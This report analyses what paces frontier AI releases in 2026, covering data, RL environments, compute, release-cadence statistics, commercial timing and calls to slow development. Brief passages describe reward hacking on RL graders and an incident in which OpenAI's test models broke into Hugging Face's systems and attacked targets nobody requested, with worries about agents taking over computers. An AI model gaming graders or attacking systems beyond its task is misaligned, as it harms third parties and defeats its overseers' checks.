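# What sets the pace of frontier AI releases: data, training environments, compute and automated research

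## How a frontier model is built and what can delay it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each is a large language model, a network of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) that developers train first to predict text and then to do useful work. Developers released such models more often in 2026 than in earlier years, and people in the field disagree about which ingredient sets the pace. The disagreement depends partly on the order of the work, because a shortage that can delay a whole project at one stage may cause no delay at another.

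The large companies publish little about their schedules, so the best public record of dates and chip counts comes from a smaller project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an open model at the Allen Institute for AI, including the time lost to crashes. The institute trained the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, on at most 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Olmo 3's durations therefore can't be taken as Astra's, but the stages come in much the same order.

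### From raw data to a base model

Building a frontier model starts with data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, over a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler. Partners supplied private material, professionals wrote examples of real office work, and earlier models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) generated synthetic data. Staff then filter the collection for quality, duplicates, personal information and illegal content. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion from it. This stage requires staff time, access to other people's data and, now that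 models write part of the material, some computing power.

Next the team must decide how much of each kind of data to use and how to set up the training. Trying every option at full size would take too much compute, so researchers train small models, expecting the results to hold for a large one. The Olmo team ran trials with models of up to 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, settled its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and then applied it to the 32-billion one. Small models score no better than chance on hard tests, so a good recipe and a bad one can look alike. The team therefore measured how well a small model predicted the text of the test items, which improves smoothly long before the model starts getting answers right. The compute a developer uses for such trials is its experiment compute, as distinct from the training compute used for the final run.

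Pretraining is the first and largest part of the final run. The model predicts each next token in the data, and after every batch the training process adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions. Pretraining Olmo 3 took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts, and used most of the project's chip time.

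Researchers track a base model's quality by its pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text that they kept out of the training data. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to N.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their mean, 0.77, is the model's loss on that text. A better model that gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 would have a loss of 0.65. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because e raised to the power of the loss is the perplexity. The first model's perplexity is about 2.15, as if it were choosing at each step between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

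OpenAI treats this number as its main measure of pretraining progress and reports that it has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. The company acknowledges that the measure has limits. OpenAI computes it on its own internal code, so it can't be compared with another developer's loss. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering the loss. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go.

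### From the base model to a release

Mid-training continues the same next-token training on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. The stage has no agreed definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the stage as using less data than pretraining but more than fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says it usually aims to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. The Olmo team ran two mid-training runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pretraining total. They included instructions and worked examples of reasoning to prepare the model for the next stage of training.

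Post-training covers everything after that. It usually begins with fine-tuning on good examples, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, define an RL environment as the actions the model can take and the files, software or simulated application that those actions affect. A task is an instruction to reach some goal in that environment, together with a grader that scores the attempt. In one of their examples, the environment is a code repository with a bug in it, where the model can read and edit the files. The model is told to fix the bug, and the grader runs a set of tests.

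A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The model makes many rollouts of the same task, and training adjusts its weights to make what it did in the high-scoring ones more likely. If all the rollouts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to learn from. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Graders also have to be robust to reward hacking, where the model gets the score without doing the work, for instance by looking up a later version of the code in which someone has already fixed the bug. These requirements make tasks slow and fairly expensive to build. Barber and Denain heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, and they cite an estimate that the computing power for RL on each task costs about $2,400 more.

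RL can also take more calendar time than its use of chips would suggest. Post-training for the first Olmo 3 reasoning model took about nine days. The final RL runs accounted for five of those days, at least one of which was lost to unstable hardware. The team then continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This extension took nearly half as long as pretraining but used roughly 12 percent as much chip time.

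Testing overlaps with training. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model of April 2026, Anthropic ran automated tests for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge on several snapshots taken during training. Two slower kinds of test, probing by outside experts and trials in which biologists worked with the model's help, used an earlier snapshot because waiting for the finished model would have taken too long. Other tests can delay a model's use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model acts as its developers intend, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

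Researchers compare finished models across years by combining many tests into a capability index. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI puts results from 41 benchmarks on one scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds the company's internal benchmarks, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

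The release of a finished model may still be delayed. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company paused RL on models meant for release for two weeks, isolated its training environments more strictly, and added monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A spokesperson told Forlini (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks.

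Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a rather different account. *奥特曼：GPT-6早训练完了，更更更强的模型很快发布* (梦晨, 2026) reported him as saying that Astra had finished training well before its release and that the paused training was for later models. The two accounts are consistent if Astra was already trained and waiting on safety work while its successors' training was paused. But Astra's training may have been less complete than Altman said. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the development of Astra itself, and OpenAI's data disclosure includes material collected as late as 6 August.

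### New-base and derived releases

Not every release goes through all of these stages, so the number of launches is a poor measure of how fast developers are building base models. A new-base release uses a newly pretrained base model, while a derived release comes from further training, shrinking or repricing an existing model. Astra is a new-base release, since OpenAI states in its data disclosure that the model is not a modification of a prior one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was the company's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, which means the releases between them drew on older pretraining. Olmo 3.1 Think, the product of those 21 extra days of RL, is a derived release. One training project can also yield two products at once, as when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude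 Mythos 5 on the same underlying model.

### Why a faster stage may not bring a faster release

In a hypothetical schedule, a release with a new base model needs 3 months of preparation (data and trial runs), 4 of pretraining with mid-training, 3 of post-training and 1 of testing. Each stage waits for the one before it, so the project takes 11 months. If better tools halved the preparation time, the project would still take 9.5 months, only about 14 percent less. A derived release that reuses the base model skips the first two stages and takes 4 months.

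Work that runs alongside other work delays the release only if it isn't finished by the time it's needed. Suppose that building the RL environments takes 5 months and starts on the first day. If they aren't needed for post-training until the end of month 7, the builders can fall two months behind without delaying anything. If they fall three months behind, the release slips by one month. The amount of work is the same in both cases, but hiring more builders would affect the release date only in the second, where it would prevent the delay.

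Here, "bottleneck" means the input that would speed up progress most if a developer had slightly more of it and the same amount of everything else. It may not be the most expensive input or the one people complain about most. Once a developer has bought enough of that input, something else becomes the bottleneck.

Now let the developer start a second model before the first is out. Suppose that it can prepare only one model at a time and pretrain only one at a time, but that it has enough chips to post-train one model while pretraining the next. The best schedule looks like this:

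| | Preparation | Pretraining | Post-training | Testing and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | months 1–3 | months 4–7 | months 8–10 | month 11 |
| Second model | months 5–7 | months 8–11 | months 12–14 | month 15 |
| Third model | months 9–11 | months 12–15 | months 16–18 | month 19 |

Each model still takes 11 months, but after the first, a new one appears every 4 months. The gap between releases now equals the length of the longest stage, pretraining. Halving preparation no longer shortens the gap, because the pretraining chips are still busy with the previous model. Halving pretraining to 2 months shortens the gap by only one month, to 3, because preparation and post-training then become the longest stages. If the developer had too few chips to pretrain and post-train at the same time, it would have to run those stages one after the other, and the gap would grow to 7 months.

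Real developers do overlap their model generations to some extent. Two weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI had already planned its largest RL run yet, which was on hold. A series of quick releases may therefore mean that a company has more projects going at once, with no single project moving faster. The schedule also leaves out quality. A developer with twice the chips can finish the same pretraining run sooner, or it can train a larger model and release it on the original date, in which case the extra chips would raise the model's score on the capability index.

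There are four competing views about which input is the bottleneck. The first is that compute sets the pace, because chips limit both the final training run and the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale". The second view is that pretraining data matters most, because its quantity and quality determine how much any later training can draw out of the base model. The third, held by Barber and Denain among others, is that training environments are the bottleneck, because much of any extra compute for RL is wasted without enough varied tasks and trustworthy graders. The fourth is that AI systems are taking over enough of the research to speed up every other stage. OpenAI thinks this could conceivably lead to a flood of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

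## How often new models appear and who decides the date

All four views are explanations for faster progress, but outsiders mostly see more frequent launches. Companies choose when to launch, so part of the change in 2026 may come from business and politics rather than training.

### How the gaps between releases have changed

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. Models that a company launched together on one day count as a single release. Together, the seven developers released a flagship every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in 2026. Segreto warns that the shortest gaps come partly from adding companies together. For example, eight developers that each launched a model every two months would produce about one a week.

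But the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, also each sped up. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. According to figures cited in 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the two companies together released a model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The article's headline figure, a new flagship every six days, also counts at least 28 models from ten Chinese developers.

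During 2026 Anthropic began releasing flagship models more often, while OpenAI slowed slightly. In an analysis for the business magazine Fast Company, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic, Sullivan (2026) found that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days from 1 July to 22 September. OpenAI went from one every 46 days to one every 51. These figures rest on very few launches, since the second period lasted 84 days, enough for about three gaps of 26 days and fewer than two of 51. GPT-5.6 could also count in either half, because OpenAI gave it to a small group of partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July (codingwithroby, 2026).

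Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, argued in June that if AI can improve itself even slightly, companies that have such AI should release models faster and faster. He said this appeared to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other developer. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tests this by counting major versions. The count is meant to exclude minor updates, though it includes Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the year to June 2026, Anthropic released six major versions, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while DeepSeek's was steady. Google fits the claim less well because its rate was nearly flat through 2025, but a burst of launches in spring 2026 left it only one release a year behind OpenAI.

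Six releases a year is one every 61 days, about twice the gap that Segreto found for Anthropic in 2026. A different counting rule can change the direction of the trend as well as its level, as Anthropic's Opus models show. *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* (prosperinai, 2026) puts Opus 4.6 in February, 4.7 in April and 4.8 in May. 新智元 dates Opus 4.8 to 28 May, Opus 5 to 24 July and Opus 5.5 to 22 September, which gives gaps of 57 and 60 days.

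| Average gap in 2026 | All Anthropic flagships | Opus models only |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 46 days | about 56 days |
| Second half, to 22 September | 26 days | about 58 days |

Anthropic nearly doubled the pace of its flagship releases, but Opus models did not come out any faster. The company now has a second flagship line, Fable, which shortens the gap between flagship releases even if neither line speeds up.

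New models arrived more slowly in 2026 if only those that took the lead on a benchmark index are counted. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which the company's software compiled automatically, lists 223 releases from ten developers. The average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 in 2025, and shrank further in the first seven months of 2026. But only 27 models took the outright lead on the index. The average of the latest five gaps between those leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. Part of that rise may be because developers held models back, since a model has to be publicly available to take the lead.

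Many of the extra launches are derived releases, and Sullivan finds that the time between wholly new flagships changed little at either company during 2026. OpenAI's longer record is less clear. The time between its fully retrained base models fell from about 14 months (GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5) to about four (GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra), but this comparison uses only two gaps.

Segreto adds that part of the recent speed-up can happen only once, because it came from developers starting to ship improvements in smaller updates instead of saving them for a yearly flagship.

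### Commercial reasons for a release date

The best evidence that companies choose their release dates is that Anthropic and OpenAI have launched flagship models on the same day twice in 2026. IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out within an hour of each other in February. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. By then Anthropic had launched eight flagships that year and OpenAI six. If each company had picked its dates at random from the 189 or so working days to that point, the expected number of shared dates would be 8 × 6 ÷ 189, or about 0.25, far fewer than the two that occurred. The sample is tiny and companies may favour certain weekdays, but it looks as if at least one of them had a finished model and was choosing when to release it.

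A rival's success can also change what a company works on. Div's *From Code Red to Code Red* reports that Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "Code Red" memo in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, took the gap of only six weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as a sign of how fiercely the companies were competing. By then, a lot of money was at stake. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached its year-end target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, while OpenAI's finance chief had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster.

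Even a short delay matters, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball (quoted in Willison, 2026), because a company recovers much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the period in which the model earns the most.

Price is another reason to launch. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. OpenAI cut prices by up to half on the same day. Anthropic said Opus's running costs fell by about 40 percent, while the list price fell by 20 percent. If both figures are right, the new model must also use about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work, so the savings came from engineering as well as a business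 decision to cut prices.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and analysts told Sullivan this could affect when they release models. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said that AI companies time releases to hold market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which tracks private investment, argued that before listing, each company has to show that its spending has produced a repeatable process rather than a single success. A steady run of launches would help show this. Arnal Dayaratna of IDC, another research firm, doubted that self-improving AI explained the faster releases and attributed them to a better understanding of the market and pressure from open models.

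### Government review and calls to slow down

Some delays came from outside the companies. GPT-5.6 spent two weeks with selected partners as part of a voluntary White House review, according to codingwithroby. By August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the resulting lull to a motor race under a caution flag. He thought the companies might be genuinely alarmed by what their models could do, but also that they might want to keep out competitors or rein in spending before going public, or might have run out of computing capacity. The lull ended with Astra on 3 September and a cluster of launches later that month. Releasing a backlog of delayed models would produce much the same pattern, even if training had continued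 at a constant rate.

Some people inside the industry also called for a slowdown. In August more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves, and that the signers were naive about China or wanted rules that would favour their own employers.

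In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large part of the internet's computers. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have done little good because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought current models were far more informative and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

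Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei combined this last step with limits on advanced chip sales to China and stronger protection against model theft, so that a slowdown wouldn't let China overtake the United States. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker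 Nvidia, disagreed with it.

The three steps have had little visible effect on release dates so far. The first doesn't delay anything by itself, and the other two depend on agreements that don't yet exist. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models. These launches conflict with the essay less than they seem to, because Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities, and the September models mainly offered roughly the performance of earlier flagships at a lower price. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, some of its models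 reached the public later than they could have.

### Models that stay inside the company

The gap between finished training and public release is the most direct evidence of how much freedom companies have to choose a release date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from mid-August and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively. When the assessment came out, Model 2 had been finished for more than three months, Model 3 for between five weeks and three months, and Model 4 for about two months at most.

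Not all of these were late launches. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that it would keep Model 2 for internal use (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company called the model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and it scored 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Zvi estimates that this gap equals about a month of progress, but suspects the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic may not have trained it for a wide range of uses. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice isn't new.

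These months came just before Anthropic's planned stock offering. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in early November that the company planned to go public later that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. If Anthropic timed its releases mainly to impress investors, it would have had good reason to launch its strongest model then. It might have held the model back out of caution, because it lacked the chips to serve customers, or because the model was worth more as a private research tool. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

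### How much timing can explain

Timing clearly moves releases by weeks and sometimes by months. Whether it can account for how good the models are is a separate matter, and some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose that a developer's best finished model improves at a steady rate, and that the public gets each model some months after training ends. If that delay never changes, the public sees the same rate of progress, only later. The two rates differ only while the delay is changing:

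public rate = internal rate × (1 − d)

Here d is the number of months the delay grows each month, and it is negative when the delay shrinks. If the delay falls from four months to one over a year, d is −3/12 and the public rate is 1.25 times the internal rate, so the public gets 15 months of progress in 12. Once the delay reaches zero, the developer has no unreleased progress left, and the public rate can no longer exceed the internal rate.

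According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its Haiku 5.5 documentation that its capabilities were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. For release timing alone to produce that over a year, the delay between finishing and releasing a model would have to shrink by 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 months. Anthropic would have had to start the year with finished models more than eight months ahead of its public ones and release nearly all of them by the end. Any company is unlikely to hold back so much for so long, given Ball's point about recovering training costs. Anthropic also still had three unreleased models in the autumn.

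METR's estimate, which includes Anthropic's unreleased models, rose to 1.9. If Anthropic had only been releasing models it had held back, including the unreleased ones should also have lowered the estimate, because progress inside the company would have been steady all along. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models also rule out a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, an explanation that the public models alone would allow.

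Releasing models more often doesn't add capability. If a developer's models gain 12 points on an index in a year, its best model at the end of the year is equally good whether it released three models that each gained 4 points or twelve that each gained 1. Delaying a particular release can improve it if the developer uses the time for more post-training, but the improvement comes from the training.

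Competition is a similarly limited explanation. Every developer has a reason to answer a rival's launch, yet in the year to June 2026 Meta released no frontier model and DeepSeek didn't speed up. Commercial pressure can push a company to spend more and to release what it has sooner, but to produce a better model, the company still has to spend the money on something that improves training.

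## The case that computing power sets the pace

Much of that money goes on chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The argument that compute sets the pace starts with the other shortages that chips can make up for. A developer that is short of data can have its existing models write more, as OpenAI did for Astra. If it is short of engineers, it can run AI agents, though people disagree about how far agents can replace researchers. It can pay outside builders for training environments, and the computing power for RL on a task already tends to cost more than the task itself. But no amount of data or talent can make up for a lack of chips, because a frontier model has to be trained on a cluster of them.

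On this view, developers release new models when new computing clusters become available. The clearest example is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Epoch AI, xAI tried to work with Oracle's cloud service, then decided it would be faster to buy its own chips. Training had to wait for Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with more than 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts now use as a unit of computing power. xAI built it in 122 days. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

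A computing cluster makes a new model possible but doesn't determine when the model arrives. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), Amodei disclosed in November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security.

### Three uses for the same chips

A developer mainly uses its chips for final training runs, experiments and serving customers. A final run ties up a large block of connected chips for weeks or months. Most experiments are smaller, but developers run a great many of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that research progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run at once and how quickly the results come back. Serving is the hardest use to plan for because it depends on customer demand.

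Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 50,000 for customers, 30,000 for experiments and 20,000 for a final training run. Customer demand then rises by a fifth. To meet it without interrupting the final run, the company has to take 10,000 chips from experiments, a third of their capacity. The next release is unaffected because its recipe is already settled, but the model after that suffers because the company tested fewer ideas for it.

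Turning customers away would protect research for a while, but customers pay for next year's chips. Anthropic faced this choice in early 2026, when its annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes strikingly frequent outages and reports that botched attempts to free up capacity made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worse at least three times, once for over a month.

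Public figures give only a rough idea of how a leading developer divides its compute. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed compute allocation as one of three measures to help outsiders follow AI development. It said, for example, that safety work used 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much compute went to final training runs or to serving customers.

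Outsiders can estimate the size of the final runs. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives an estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. The estimate assumes a 300-megawatt cluster running for three months at 40 percent of its top speed. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A 300-megawatt cluster is 21 percent of that, and three months is a quarter of a year, so the run would have used about 5 percent of what that total capacity could do in a year. This figure is a rough guess that rests on another estimate, but the assumptions would have to be far off for one final run to have taken up most of the company's compute.

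### The best length for a training run

Compute also affects release dates through the length of a training run. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training now, or wait and train for a shorter time with better chips and methods. In *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued that this choice limits how long any run should last.

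Their reasoning uses effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for improvements in the algorithms that use them. Let the run start at time S and end at a fixed deadline T, and let g be the rate at which the effective compute available per month grows. If the developer keeps the hardware and methods it started with, the whole run delivers

C(S) = (T − S) × e^(gS),

where one unit is a month of training at today's speed. The first factor is the length of the run, which shrinks as the start moves later. The second is its speed, which grows. To find the best starting date, take the derivative:

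dC/dS = e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1].

This is positive as long as T − S is greater than 1/g, so waiting helps until 1/g remains and hurts after that. The best run therefore lasts 1/g.

If effective compute triples every year, g is ln 3, or 1.10 per year, and the best length for a training run is 0.91 years, about 11 months. If it grows tenfold a year, g is 2.30 and the best length is just over 5 months. Faster research would by itself lead developers to train for less time and release more often, so frequent launches can be a result of faster progress as well as a sign of it.

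A run that misses the ideal length loses little. With threefold growth and a deadline 24 months away, an 11-month run delivers 36.2 units, while a 6-month or 18-month run delivers 31.2. In general, a run of half the ideal length still gets 82 percent of the maximum. A company that has competitors to worry about, or needs its chips for something else, would often be right to accept that loss, so 1/g is better read as an upper limit on run length than as a forecast.

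The limit depends heavily on which inputs you assume will grow. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* puts g at 0.281 per year and the longest sensible run at 42.6 months if only hardware improves. Adding better software shortens the limit to 14 or 15 months, the headline result in 2022. *The longest training run* also gives 9.1 months for better hardware with rising budgets, and 2.5 months for all three together. The last figure looks too short, because adding the growth rates implied by the other three figures gives a limit of about 6.5 months.

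Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of the limit on training run length, counting hardware and software progress together, to about 9 months. This corresponds to effective compute growing about 3.8-fold a year. It found that frontier runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that they would reach the limit around 2027. After that, on this estimate, developers can no longer add compute by training for longer and will depend more on getting more or better chips.

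The weakest assumption is that a run can't be upgraded midway. The Olmo team doubled its GPUs partway through pretraining, and a developer can also resume training an old base model when new chips arrive. New algorithms are harder to add to a half-trained network, though developers can add some improvements, such as better data, at any point. The formula also assumes that capacity grows smoothly, but it jumps when a data centre opens. A company whose new cluster will be ready in two months may do better to wait for it, even if the formula implies starting today.

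### Lead times for new data centres

Large clusters take years to build, and the wait grows with their size. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait at each level of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
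| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. This wouldn't necessarily slow growth if investors were willing to pay for several tenfold increases at once. But nobody knows what a cluster a thousand times larger would earn, and when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chipmakers and investors reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund an increase of about ten times, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and look at the returns before deciding on the next increase. The wait between decisions therefore grows with lead times. On the trend at the time of the analysis, OpenAI would have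 had a trillion dollars' worth of compute by about 2030, but longer lead times move the date to about 2035.

Investors were checking the returns on spending on computing power in late 2026. According to Infobae's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, almost unchanged since September and nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter. Four of its computing contracts commit it to about $710 billion over several years. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell it computing power, fell 9.4 and 12 percent respectively. OpenAI didn't confirm the figures but said its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

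The effect may be smaller than estimated. Colossus took four months to build, when one to two years would have been normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and better measures of a model's economic value might let investors decide before it reaches customers. Epoch AI concedes that the added delay could be as small as four months for each tenfold increase. Spending figures also don't show a slowdown yet. The 2035 date starts from compute spending that grew 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 was about three times what it spent in 2025. But those plans relied on data centres ordered earlier, so a slowdown caused by lead times would appear only later.

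The argument also applies to a company's whole stock of chips rather than to a single training run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving final runs a larger share of their total compute. If the Mythos estimate is roughly right, that share is small enough to grow a lot.

### What happens when the leaders can't take a larger share

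For now, the leading developers can also expand by taking over chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Other model developers, recommendation systems and cloud customers used the rest. These estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between frontier models and other work.

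Computing power at the two leading companies has been growing faster than the world's supply. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also became more efficient, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year. World AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that new capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year.

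Such a gap in growth rates can't last. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of world compute, and that their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share would then rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five. Well before that, they would be competing for the same chips with nearly everyone else who uses AI. There were already signs of this in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent.

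Once the leaders' share of the world's compute stops growing, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Epoch AI starts from about $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year from there would bring spending to $4 trillion in 2029, or nearly 4 percent of the world's current output, and $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

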